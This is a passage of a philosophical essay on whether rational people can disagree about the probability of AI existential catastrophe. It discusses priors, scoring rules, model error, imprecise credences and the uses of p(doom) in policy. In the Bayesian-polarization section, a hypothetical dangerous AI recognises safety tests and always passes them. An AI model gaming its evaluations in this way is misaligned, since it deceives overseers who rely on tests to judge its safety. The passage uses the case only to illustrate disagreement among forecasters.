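The dispute matters to anyone who suspects that their estimate comes from the people around them. Suppose a safety researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 30% realises that she would have said 1% if she had trained in a laboratory where nobody worried about it. If the evidence allows only one estimate, at least one of the two laboratories would have led her to an irrational one, and she has a reason to become less sure. If the evidence allows both, Schoenfield thinks she needn't change her estimate much, because she would have ended up with a rational one either way. This argument can reassure her only if she already has grounds for thinking that the evidence allows both.

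### Truth and error

Another defence of permissivism starts from William James's remark that we have two aims in forming beliefs, to believe truths and to avoid errors. Someone could avoid every error by believing nothing, but would then believe no truths. In "Evidence Can Be Permissive", Kelly suggests that people may reasonably weigh these aims differently, and so reach different credences on the same evidence. He finds this plausible without fully endorsing it. In *Online Papers*, he describes the paper as a reply to White that argues against uniqueness.

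One argument that two people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence is that one may care more about believing truths and the other more about avoiding errors. Horowitz, in *Epistemic Value and the “Jamesian Goals”*, argues that this doesn't work for credences, or degrees of belief. Philosophers who treat accuracy as the aim of belief measure it with scoring rules, which penalise a credence according to its distance from the truth. The rules they usually accept are "strictly proper", meaning that you always expect the credence you actually have to receive the smallest penalty.

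For example, suppose your evidence makes catastrophe 10% likely, and the penalty is the square of the distance between your stated credence x and the truth (1 if catastrophe happens, 0 if it doesn't). Your expected penalty is:

0.1 × (1 − x)² + 0.9 × x²

If you believe the chance of catastrophe is 10%, your expected penalty under a squared-error scoring rule is 0.09 if you say 10%, 0.10 if you say 0% and 0.13 if you say 30%. A logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes far more severely, with an infinite penalty for saying 0% if catastrophe happens, but saying 10% still gives the best expected score. Two people who both believe the chance is 10% should therefore give the same number, even if they have very different attitudes to error.

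Some other rules would separate them, but these rules have a drawback. If the penalty is the plain distance from the truth, someone whose evidence supports 10% does best by answering 0%, which means reporting a certainty they don't have. Horowitz concludes that there is probably no plausible argument from James's two aims to permissivism about credences. A special fear of missing a catastrophe may be a good reason to take precautions when the risk is 10%, but it isn't a reason to estimate the risk at 30%.

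### Two priors

Scoring rules don't determine how someone arrives at the 10% estimate, and subjective Bayesians think rational people can arrive at different estimates from the same evidence. They think people's credences must obey the laws of probability and be updated by Bayes' rule, but that these requirements leave a great deal of freedom in choosing priors.

Suppose one person puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%. They then learn something that both consider ten times as probable if the catastrophe will happen as if it won't. The first person's odds rise from 1:999 to 10:999, or about 1%, and the second person's rise from 1:9 to 10:9, or about 53%. Both have updated correctly and they agree about what the evidence shows, but one now thinks catastrophe very unlikely and the other thinks it more likely than not.

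The table continues the example with further, independent evidence of the same strength:

| Pieces of evidence | Lower prior | Higher prior | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10% | 9.9 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 52.6% | 51.6 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 91.7% | 82.6 |
| 3 | 50.0% | 99.1% | 49.1 |
| 4 | 90.9% | 99.9% | 9.0 |

The second person's odds are 111 times the first person's in every row, but the gap in percentage points grows much larger before it shrinks. After two alarming discoveries, an observer might conclude that one of them was ignoring the evidence, even though both had responded equally strongly to each discovery.

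A permissivist who allows both priors must also allow both later estimates. After one piece of evidence, the permitted range runs from 1% to 53%, even though priors of 0.1% and 10% can sound like a modest difference between two people who doubt that AI will be catastrophic. Defenders of uniqueness would say that at least one of the two people started with the wrong prior. They would have to explain what makes a prior correct, which Carnap tried and failed to do.

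### When priors wash out

Subjective Bayesians often reply to worries about priors by pointing out that enough evidence makes the priors irrelevant. In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem of this kind. As *Change My View?* (2026) explains it, if two Bayesians with non-dogmatic priors observe the same complete and infinite sequence of evidence, their credences about future events will converge. Roughly, "non-dogmatic" means that neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible. *Essays on Learning and Induction* calls this convergence the "washing out" of priors.

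Two people who see the same coin tosses can reach different estimates if they start with different priors, but the gap shrinks as they see more tosses. One person starts with a 10% credence in heads (a Beta(1,9) prior) and the other with 90% (Beta(9,1)). After two tosses with one head, their credences are 17% and 83%. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, they are 49.6% and 50.4%, a difference that would matter to hardly anyone.

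The theorem guarantees agreement only in the limit, with no bound on how long it takes. One participant in the 2023 collaboration started at 0.0000001%. Bringing that person to 50% would take nine independent pieces of evidence that each multiply the odds by ten, compared with three for someone who started at 0.1%. For any fixed amount of evidence short of proof, someone with a low enough prior will remain unconvinced.

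Nobody can estimate the danger of building superintelligence by watching many civilisations do it, the way you can estimate a coin's odds by tossing it many times. People have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how weaker systems behave, and they may not get enough of it in time.

People can also disagree about what indirect evidence means. Suppose a powerful new system passes every safety test. An optimist thinks a safe system is much more likely to do this than a dangerous one. A pessimist thinks a dangerous system would recognise the tests and always pass them, while a safe one might sometimes fail by accident, so the pass makes her slightly more worried. Their estimates move further apart, though both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) notes that even vanishingly small uncertainty about how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis can lead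 to substantial disagreement in the long run. Nielsen and Stewart add, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, that a finite amount of shared evidence can leave ideally rational people further apart than before, and show that even an infinite stream can do so if the priors don't meet conditions like those of Blackwell and Dubins.

*The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) defends a different approach, which makes eventual convergence to the truth a basic requirement on credences. This requirement counts against priors of exactly 0 and 1, but it doesn't determine whether a prior should be 0.1% or 10%, because enough evidence would lead someone who started with either one to the truth.

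### Whether people share the evidence on AI

Uniqueness applies only to people with the same evidence, so its defenders can accept that many disagreements about AI are between rational people. In Feldman's example, two housemates hear a six o'clock forecast of rain. One stays up and hears a revised forecast of dry weather. They wake up with different beliefs, and both are reasonable.

Employees of AI companies may have seen test results that their employers never published. People also differ in how much of the public evidence they know, and many of the specialists in Field's survey barely knew the idea of instrumental convergence. Someone who has never encountered an argument is unlikely to have considered what it shows, even though an argument isn't evidence in the way that a test result is.

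Feldman thinks private evidence can't make it reasonable for two people to keep disagreeing once each knows the other has such evidence. Suppose you and a friend look out over a courtyard. You seem to see the dean standing in the middle, and your friend, whose eyesight is as good as yours, sees nobody. You can't show your friend your visual experience, but you both know that one of you is mistaken, and neither knows which. Feldman says you should both suspend judgement, because evidence that someone has evidence for a claim is itself evidence for the claim.

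The principle gives an outsider a reason to take notice when an employee says that confidential results have alarmed her. But an outsider who can't find out whether the employee's colleagues drew the same conclusion may still reasonably reach a different estimate from hers.

Other philosophers think people can never fully share their evidence on questions like these. *Religious Disagreements and Epistemic Rationality* (2013) argues that different starting points lead people to disagree about what the evidence is and how to weigh it. *Rational Disagreement Defended* (2010) argues that peers may rationally believe they have different evidence, and that this can justify different attitudes. In the AI dispute, one person may count the extinctions that followed humans' spread across the continents as evidence about superintelligence, while another sees only a loose analogy.

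Schoenfield warns against explaining every disagreement by differences in evidence. Palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs have mostly read the same books and papers. Their life experiences differ, but if knowing the layout of grocery stores in Ohio counted as relevant evidence, we could no longer say that a palaeontologist knows more about dinosaurs than a philosopher does. Unequal evidence probably explains a good deal of the disagreement among AI researchers at large, many of whom haven't studied the arguments about AI risk. It explains less of the gap that remained in 2023 between people who had spent two months exchanging arguments.

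### Deep disagreement

In 1985 the philosopher Robert Fogelin argued that some disagreements are too deep for argument to resolve. Ordinary arguments work because people share many beliefs and ways of settling questions. Two people who disagree about a train time can both consult the timetable. In a deep disagreement, people's background assumptions conflict, so neither side finds the other's reasons very persuasive. One of Fogelin's examples was abortion, where people may agree about the biology and still disagree about whether a foetus has the moral status of a person.

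Parts of the AI dispute look like the kind of disagreement Fogelin had in mind. For example, another theoretical argument won't persuade someone who trusts only demonstrated behaviour. But the participants in the 2023 collaboration could agree on what would count as evidence, so they still shared a good deal. Their disagreement may persist because decisive evidence is hard to get, rather than because they lack common ground. The argument over whether humanity should willingly hand power to AI systems comes closer to Fogelin's idea, since it concerns values.

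A disagreement can be deep without both sides being rational. An astrologer and an astronomer may agree on too little to argue productively, but the astrologer is still wrong about what the evidence supports.

### Estimates near 0 and near 1

White argues mainly against what he calls extreme permissivism, the view that the same evidence could make it rational either to believe a claim or to disbelieve it. Tokhadze (2022) offers an improved version of one of White's arguments in *Extreme Permissivism Revisited*, while *On “Epistemic Permissiveness”* argues that White's own arguments fail. If extreme permissivism is false, the evidence on AI might still allow estimates of both 5% and 15%, but it couldn't allow both 1% and 90%.

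Schultheis (2018), in *Belief and Evidence*, raises a problem for anyone whose estimate is near the edge of a permitted range. Suppose the evidence allows anything from 2% to 20%, but nobody knows the exact limits. Someone at 20% can't be sure that her estimate is rational, though she can be sure that 10% would be. It then seems irrational to stay at 20%, which contradicts the assumption that the evidence allows it. Schoenfield's permissivist could answer that 10% would be less accurate by her own standards. But the problem should still trouble people who defend an extreme figure only by saying that reasonable people can disagree.

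An estimate near zero could be right if catastrophe would require a long series of failures that nobody has yet observed. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, an essay in From the New World, criticizes the habit of giving unprecedented disasters at least a 1% chance. The probability that 20 fair coins all land heads is below one in a million, and for 40 coins it is below one in a trillion. The essay argues that probabilities in large, complex systems often approach 0 or 1 in this way, and that past scientific and industrial revolutions reached diminishing returns long before anything like superintelligence.

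The coin example gives one in a million only because the coins land independently, whereas the failures that lead to an AI catastrophe might share a cause, such as reckless competition between companies. If you are 99% sure of a model that gives one in a million, but think the chance would be 50% if the model were wrong, your overall estimate should be about 0.5%. To stay near one in a million, you would have to be about 99.9998% sure of the model. A reader's comment under the essay adds that small chances of several specific scenarios add up, so ten scenarios with a 0.1% chance each make 1%. These objections leave 0.1% defensible for someone who has good reasons to doubt the whole argument for AI risk, but make one in a billion very hard to defend.

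An estimate near 100% is easiest to support if it has no time limit. The argument is that people will eventually build superintelligence, will never fully understand it, and will have to keep it under control forever, because a single failure would be final. Even a risk of 1% a year, if it never fell, would make the chance of catastrophe within a thousand years 99.996%.

But the conclusion depends on the danger staying constant. If the annual risk began at 1% and fell by 2% of its value each year, because people learned from experience, the total chance of catastrophe would never exceed about 39%. The pessimist also has to rule out other ways to survive. Someone who gives each of the four survival stories a 1% chance puts the chance of catastrophe at about 96%. Yampolskiy's 99.99% would require giving each about 0.0025%, including the one in which governments ban the research. An estimate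 above 90% is much easier to defend if it assumes that somebody builds superintelligence soon using present methods.

Whether people with such estimates are "reasonable" depends on which of the word's three senses you use. In the weakest sense, people are reasonable if they are blameless, as careful people at either end of the range can be. Feldman considers that standard too lenient because it also covers beliefs that rest on confusion. In the strictest sense, at most one of two people with the same evidence and different credences can be reasonable, and a defender of uniqueness can believe this without knowing which one it is.

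Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the intermediate sense, on which an estimate need only lie within the range that the evidence allows. *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* argues that permissivism fails to make many philosophical disagreements faultless, so nobody should assume that it makes disagreements about AI faultless. At the end of the 2023 collaboration, the worried group's median odds were about 208 times the skeptics'. If both groups had the same evidence and agreed about how strongly it counted, that whole factor must have come from their priors. Both medians would then be reasonable in this sense only if rational people could start with odds that far apart.

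## Whether anyone may hold a firm probability

Perhaps rational people can start with odds that far apart, or perhaps one side started in the wrong place and nobody can show which. Either way, it can seem presumptuous to hold a firm estimate of AI existential risk. The argument for that conclusion runs roughly as follows:

1. People who have studied AI risk carefully give estimates from near 0 to near 1.
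2. None of them has a method or a track record that makes them clearly the best judge of it.
3. So careful study often leads people to an estimate far from the one the evidence supports, and you can't rule out that this happened to you.
4. Nobody should hold a firm estimate that came from such an unreliable process.

The third step needs some care, because part of the spread comes from people answering different questions or having different evidence. The 2023 collaboration removed much of those differences, but a large gap remained.

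Whether the argument rules out a firm probability depends on what "firm" means. It works best against extreme credences. If careful people often go wrong about this subject, your chance of being wrong is much larger than 0.01%, so you can hardly be 99.99% sure of your answer.

It is a weaker argument against precise credences, because learning that you may be wrong can change your credence without turning it into a range. For example, moving to the AI researchers' mean of 16.2% would give you a precise credence that isn't extreme.

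The case against resilient credences, meaning probabilities that new evidence would barely change, is stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others. Someone who suspects that she judged the arguments badly should expect to change her probability a good deal after a clear experiment on whether trained systems seek power. She can still ignore the tenth restatement of an argument she already knows.

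### Extreme estimates and the chance of a mistake

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for mistakes in an argument about risk. When experts calculate that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance, they have found its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. The overall probability must also cover the possibility that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then:

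P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a skeptic has an argument that puts AI existential risk at 0.01%. She thinks the argument has a 5% chance of being unsound, and that the risk is 5% if it is:

0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0026

Her estimate should be about 0.26%, which is 26 times the figure her argument gave. About 96% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A version of her argument that gave 0.001% would barely lower the total, unless it was also less likely to contain a mistake.

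Unsound arguments are common even in established sciences. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of their papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also suggest judging separately whether an argument's background theory is adequate, whether its model fits the case and whether its calculations are right. Even simple calculations go wrong, as when hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong despite knowing that lives depend on them.

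In arguments about AI, the theory is the weakest of the three, because there is still no tested theory of what goals an advanced AI would have. A 5% chance of a serious flaw therefore seems low for any argument about AI catastrophe.

One objection is that doubts about an argument could lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues reply that this is true of moderate estimates, but that almost any other figure is higher than 0.01%. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so the doubt never goes away. They answer that independent arguments can shrink it. If the skeptic found a second, independent argument for 0.01% that also had a 5% chance of being unsound, the chance that both were unsound would be only 0.25%, and her overall estimate of the risk would drop to about 0.02%. But independence is hard to establish, because two arguments for safety may share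 an assumption, for example that future systems will resemble today's.

The formula can't show that the risk is high. If the skeptic puts the chance of a flaw at 1% and the risk given a flaw at 1%, her total is only 0.02%. Both 1% figures are guesses, and better mathematics won't replace them.

Ord and colleagues note that the same reasoning lowers extremely high estimates. Suppose a pessimist has an argument that puts the risk at 99%, thinks it has a 20% chance of being unsound, and puts the risk at 5% if it is:

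0.99 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 ≈ 0.80

Her odds fall from 99:1 to about 4:1, roughly the same factor by which the skeptic's rise. She could object that the risk would still be high if this argument failed, because there are other arguments for doom. If she puts it at 90% in that case, her total is about 97%. To stay at 99%, she would have to think the risk was 99% even if the argument was unsound, and then the argument would add nothing to her estimate.

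### Why arguments for doom may be less reliable than they seem

There are special reasons to allow a large chance of error in an argument that catastrophe is nearly certain. The economist Tyler Cowen gives one in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), on his blog Marginal Revolution. He argues that because it is easier to destroy than to create, it is easier to describe how everything ends than how a complicated society adapts and holds together. He thinks that the longer people discuss the future in the abstract, the more pessimistic they become, regardless of what the future will actually be like.

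Bayes' rule gives a way to correct for the fact that clever people can argue convincingly for false conclusions. Suppose they would come up with a convincing argument for doom 90% of the time if doom was coming, and 60% of the time if it wasn't. Hearing such an argument should then multiply your odds of doom by only 1.5, which would raise an estimate of 10% to about 14%. Without this correction, you might raise it to 90%.

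AI researchers are also a self-selected group. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, that many enter the field because they believe AI can change the world, then spend their time among people who agree. They also say that a high p(doom) seems to have become a way to show commitment in the safety community. This could explain why a weak argument would convince many people in a group, but it doesn't show that the argument is weak. People who enjoy building AI or profit from it may likewise favor reassuring arguments.

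Long chains of reasoning also make near-certainty harder to justify. For a ten-step argument to reach 99%, each step would need a probability of about 99.9% given the earlier ones. Soares's objection to Carlsmith's method applies here too, since people may set the later probabilities too low. Pessimists can also reply that there are many routes to disaster, so if one argument fails, the others may still hold. That reply helps only if the routes don't share a doubtful step, and most of them require people to build AI far more capable than today's systems.

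Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, looks at what happens when the probability of each step is very uncertain. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6%, and he thinks we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. He considers averages misleading when the possible values differ by orders of magnitude. But you can agree that the risk is probably below 3% and still have a much higher credence in catastrophe. If you think there is a 60% chance that the true risk is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 30%, your credence in catastrophe should be 12.6%, almost all of it from the possibility that the risk is 30%.

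### Whether a credence should be a single number

A person who puts the risk from AI at 12.6% may seem to claim more than she knows, even though the figure isn't extreme. The philosopher James Joyce argues that evidence is often too incomplete or ambiguous to support one number, and that a rational person's credence should then be imprecise. Suppose one coin is fair, and all you know about another is that its chance of landing heads is between 5% and 95%. If you say 50% for both, you treat them alike, even though you know the first coin's chance exactly and almost nothing about the second's. On Joyce's view, your credence for the second coin should be a range. Similarly, someone who has read everything about AI risk might have a credence of 1% to 20%.

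Philosophers represent such a state of belief as a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains that the standard rule is to update each probability in the set separately when new evidence arrives. If someone's range for catastrophe is 1% to 20%, and they find evidence that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as it would be otherwise, their new range is about 9% to 71%. This is much wider in percentage points, even though they have learned something.

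Expressing total uncertainty about AI as a range of every probability between 0 and 1 causes a worse problem, because you then can't learn from experience. The range will still include every probability after any amount of inconclusive evidence, since some member of it starts low enough to stay near 0. To learn, you have to exclude some probabilities at the start, and the limits you choose are as hard to justify as a single figure. For example, it is hard to say why the range should begin at 1% rather than 0.8%.

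The best-known objection concerns action. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people always have single-number credences. He considers a person who cares only about money and knows that she is about to be offered two bets on some claim H, one right after the other:

| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
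| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

If her credence in H is p, bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars to her on average, and bet B is worth 25p − 10. Bet A is therefore attractive if p is below 60%, and bet B if p is above 40%. Every probability is below 60%, above 40%, or both, so anyone with a single credence will take at least one bet.

Now suppose her credence is a range from 10% to 80%. At 80%, bet A loses $5 on average, and at 10%, bet B loses $7.50. If she may refuse any bet that loses money on average at some credence in her range, she may refuse both. She would then get nothing, when taking both would have guaranteed her $5. Elga thinks no rational person would do that, and that no other rule for acting on imprecise credences works either.

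The same problem arises for lower ranges if the stakes are changed. Suppose someone's probability for H ranges from 1% to 20%. Bet A loses her $85 if H is true and wins her $10 if it is false, while bet B wins her $90 if H is true and loses her $5 if it is false. Taking both bets would still guarantee her $5, but she could refuse both.

Nobody could collect on a bet on human extinction, but some policies work like these bets. A government might reject a safety programme because the risk could be as low as 1%, and then reject a profitable AI project because the risk could be as high as 20%. If the programme would have protected the country from the project's dangers for less than the project would have earned, approving both would have left the country better off whatever the risk was.

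One solution is to always act on the middle of your range. Elga originally wrote that people who followed this rule would bet exactly as if they had single credences, so the range itself would make no difference. His later correction accepts a counterexample by the philosopher Sarah Moss, and adds that it makes the rule look even worse. The 1% to 20% range shows how the rule can go wrong. Its middle is 10.5%, which the evidence in the earlier example would raise to 54%. But the middle of the updated range is only 40%, so someone following the rule would act differently from someone who started at 10.5% and updated by Bayes' rule.

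Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga assumes too much about rational choice, and that someone with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The simplest way is for her to judge the two bets together as a plan. Refusing both pays nothing and accepting both pays $5 whatever happens, so she can rule out refusing both without deciding how likely H is. She may still take only one of the bets.

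The problem with this reply is that it makes her attitude to bet B depend on the past. She must accept B if she has already refused bet A, but could refuse it if nobody had offered her A, although B would have exactly the same consequences in both cases. Defenders of imprecision can answer that plans often bind people in this way. Someone who has skipped breakfast, for example, has to eat lunch. But skipping breakfast makes lunch more valuable, and refusing A has no such effect on B.

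Joyce's view also has an internal problem. He holds that credences are rational because of their accuracy, or closeness to the truth. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, argue that he can't combine this with imprecise credences. They rely on a proof that no scoring rule for imprecise credences is strictly proper, whereas the usual rules for precise credences are.

The dispute continues and has practical consequences. *Should you go with your best guess?* defends indeterminate beliefs but says that they might leave us clueless about how our decisions affect the distant future. If your range of probabilities is wide enough, the same safety project may look helpful at one end and harmful at the other. In July 2026 a forum post shared Elga's paper *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* under the same title and gave his conclusion as a reason not to worry about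 such cluelessness.

### A single number held loosely

You can respect Joyce's point about poor evidence without using ranges, by keeping a single number but holding it with low resilience. You would say 50% for both coins, but your figure for the second would be less resilient, like the newcomer's estimate for the unfamiliar coin. Carr (2019) observes that the theory of single-number credences already has well-understood rules for how credences should fit together, change with evidence and influence preferences.

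In a comment under Clifton's *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, a reader argues that it would be silly to say the chance of rain is 0.50496847, because the extra digits suggest a well-supported estimate and no ordinary decision would depend on them. These reasons don't make single numbers wrong in principle. A person who says "about 10%" can have one credence and still be honest about how little supports it.

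Low resilience affects what you should do, even when the probability is the same. Suppose a costly precaution is worth taking only if AI existential risk is above 15%. Two officials both put it at 10%, and each can pay for a study before deciding. The first expects the study to leave her estimate between 9% and 11%. The second expects a two-thirds chance of ending up at 1% and a one-third chance of ending up at 28%, which averages 10%. The study is useless to the first official because she will reject the precaution whatever it finds. It could be well worth paying for to the second, because it has a one-in-three chance of changing her decision.

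This doesn't satisfy everyone, because the officials' equal credences would require them to act alike if they had to decide today. Someone who thinks poor evidence should itself make people more cautious, even when no more evidence is coming, will want either the officials' beliefs or their decision rule to reflect how good their evidence is.

For most people in the AI debate, a loose single number seems good enough. It avoids the problem raised by Elga's bets and gives them a reason to look for evidence. But they have to avoid treating a figure such as 10% as a measured frequency, like the rate of road accidents.

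### Whether governments should use these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments will read the figures in just that way. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events, or to companies using forecasts of AI existential risk for their own decisions. They object to using them to justify public policy, because a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster might supply such reasons:

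- Past cases. An insurer can estimate your risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligence or lose control of it.
- A theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts, and physics lets them work out how often large ones should happen. No comparable model covers technological progress and government.
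- Judgement. Without cases or a theory, forecasters can only report a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor call such figures "feelings dressed up as numbers".

A good track record can be a reason to trust a forecaster's guess, but they argue that it can't reveal a habit of overestimating rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never says less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their answers will differ for only one event in a hundred, and by less than one percentage point. Showing reliably that the other forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule and about a trillion under the squared-error rule.

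This shows that nobody could tell from scores whether someone who says 1% should have said one in a million. It is less relevant to many disputes about AI. If a forecaster gave 12% to a hundred events whose true chance was 1%, about one would happen instead of twelve, and everyone would notice. But forecasters don't have a hundred events that resemble an AI takeover.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development that depend on a high estimate of the risk, and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they advise governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal and to prepare for catastrophe mainly through resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand shocks rather than the firmness of a credence. A power grid that can survive a cyberattack is useful whether the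 attacker is a criminal gang or an AI. They expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, and to stay under people's control. If that is right, they think drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse.

That last claim is open to an objection that Aryeh Englander made in a comment under the essay on AI Snake Oil, the earlier name of Narayanan and Kapoor's site. People who say that nobody can estimate the risk can't also be confident that restricting AI would increase it. Englander is happy with policies that do good if the risk is low, but asks why they shouldn't also have to do good if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a footnote that the burden of proof is on whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a political principle, and someone could reject it while accepting everything they say about forecasting.

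Another reader argued that AI risk, unlike asteroid risk, has no clear "do nothing" case to compare a policy with. We can ask how likely an asteroid catastrophe is if nobody tries to prevent it. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies make their systems controllable partly because customers want products that work. A government therefore needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, and a bare p(doom) doesn't include that.

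*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those of the engineers who tried to stop the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart, killing its crew. Like people who warn about AI, the engineers had no large statistical trials. The paper argues that officials who manage risks constantly have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities based on experts' judgement, and that doing nothing is just one of their options.

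For example, a precaution that costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of losing $1 trillion is worth the money on average if the risk is above 0.2%. An official who refuses it because nobody knows the risk acts as though the risk were below 0.2%, unless she has another reason for refusing. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that legitimacy is such a reason, but the official still has to decide how much risk she will accept for the sake of legitimacy.

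An obvious objection is that this reasoning would let anyone block anything by describing a big enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. This doesn't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust those probabilities. They think that treating extinction as unfathomably bad means sacrificing every other goal because of a probability nobody can support.

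### Chappell on agnosticism and confident dismissal

Richard Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami, agrees that he can't defend an exact estimate, but thinks agnosticism is a reason to take the risk seriously. Someone who doesn't know how to estimate existential risk should divide their confidence between several methods, such as extrapolating from humanity's survival so far, deferring to specialists, or judging the arguments directly. Some of these methods give alarming results. If someone gives even a 10% weight to a method that estimates the risk at 10%, their overall estimate can't be below 1%, however low the other methods' estimates are.

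Chappell thinks anything from about 0.1% to 5% is reasonable for the chance of an existential catastrophe of any kind this century, and leans towards 1%, though he concedes that he basically made these numbers up. He draws an analogy with nuclear power, where he trusts that any given reactor is very unlikely to fail catastrophically but still wants it to have safety engineers. He thinks only someone who could put existential risk below perhaps one in a million could justify spending nothing to reduce it, but he doesn't think the argument justifies spending almost everything on it.

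In January 2026 he turned to philosophers who confidently dismiss AI risk. He said he often couldn't tell whether they thought the risk was negligible or thought people should ignore it even if it wasn't, and that both positions seemed pretty unreasonable to him. He offered a deliberately minimal argument and asked them which premise they rejected:

1. People will develop superintelligence eventually, and nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away. It has at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years.
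2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it.
3. We should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment.
4. So AI risk urgently deserves more research and some precautions.

Chappell's argument is compatible with a p(doom) below 1%. If superintelligence had a 1% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of then causing catastrophe, the overall risk would be 0.1%. The argument requires only that a 0.1% risk is too high to ignore.

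A reader who works as an AI researcher rejected the first premise. He argued that most decades won't be the one when superintelligence arrives, so the starting probability for any particular decade is far below 1%. He thought recent progress shouldn't raise it, because language models lack abilities that general intelligence requires, such as noticing what they can't do and learning it efficiently. He recalled that Ada Lovelace warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas about Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine. The field seemed to be moving fast then, but the first general-purpose electronic computer came a century later.

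Chappell answered that superintelligence is much more likely than average to arrive in a decade when progress is startling and some leading experts expect it soon. He said Lovelace's contemporaries should have thought their own time unusually promising, but still been about 99% sure that they would soon hit an obstacle. His argument requires only the remaining 1%, which a skeptic could grant while still believing that superintelligence almost certainly won't arrive soon.

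The same reader said that AI safety is neither neglected nor tractable, because companies and governments already take it seriously and nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist. This objects to what Chappell recommends, not to his view of the risk. It is strongest against people who want to spend more on safety and weakest against his complaint about philosophers who think the subject isn't worth discussing.

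Another reader put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at one in ten million and denied that the matter was urgent. The model-error formula makes that figure hard to defend. If the risk would be 1% were the reader's reasoning unsound, the figure can be right only if the chance of unsound reasoning is at most one in 100,000.

The commenters also disagreed about whether experts' worries should count. One said that people should defer to climate scientists because they form a real expert community with reliable methods, whereas many intelligent people have also believed in alien visitors. He added that an estimate of a 2% chance of superintelligence within a decade is unfalsifiable, because the estimate would hardly be undermined if superintelligence didn't arrive. Another replied that superintelligence, unlike the supernatural, doesn't conflict with known science, and that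 several serious companies are trying to build it.

A more general weakness of such arguments is that anyone can attach "at least 1%" to a strange claim, and denying it then sounds arrogant. If you did that for 500 unrelated disasters, you would expect about five of them to happen. A minimum probability therefore needs its own support. For AI, Chappell can point to fast progress and worried specialists, which is more than most strange claims have in their favor. People who consider neither good evidence will not accept his 1%.

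### Cowen and Alexander on whether deep uncertainty is reassuring

Cowen draws nearly the opposite lesson from uncertainty. He argues in his 2023 post that nobody who saw the first printing presses could have predicted their long-run effects, and that nobody can predict the effects of AI now. He therefore answers predictions of catastrophe with "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. He considers extinction one distant possibility among many, and thinks that its being as credible as the others shouldn't impress anyone much. He concludes that "we should take the plunge".

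Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, accused Cowen of reasoning from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine", which Alexander calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, and that uncertainty would not be comforting. Alexander then tries three ways to make Cowen's argument work and rejects them all.

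Cowen might mean that inventions have never wiped out humanity, so the starting probability that AI will is very low. Alexander replies that one could just as well count the times a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which would give a probability near 100%. Choosing between these comparisons requires arguments, which Cowen doesn't offer.

Listing extinction as one of about a hundred possible futures doesn't make its probability one in a hundred, because the futures aren't equally likely and several may end in the same way. Similarly, the aliens on a ship might be missionaries, scientists or long dead, but listing more possibilities doesn't make the ship safer.

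The last reading is that a danger counts as zero until somebody proves it. Alexander compares this with early statements that there was no evidence of the coronavirus spreading between people, made before anyone had done a study. When you can't prove something either way, he says, you have to make your best guess. His own guess was a 33% chance that AI would cause human extinction.

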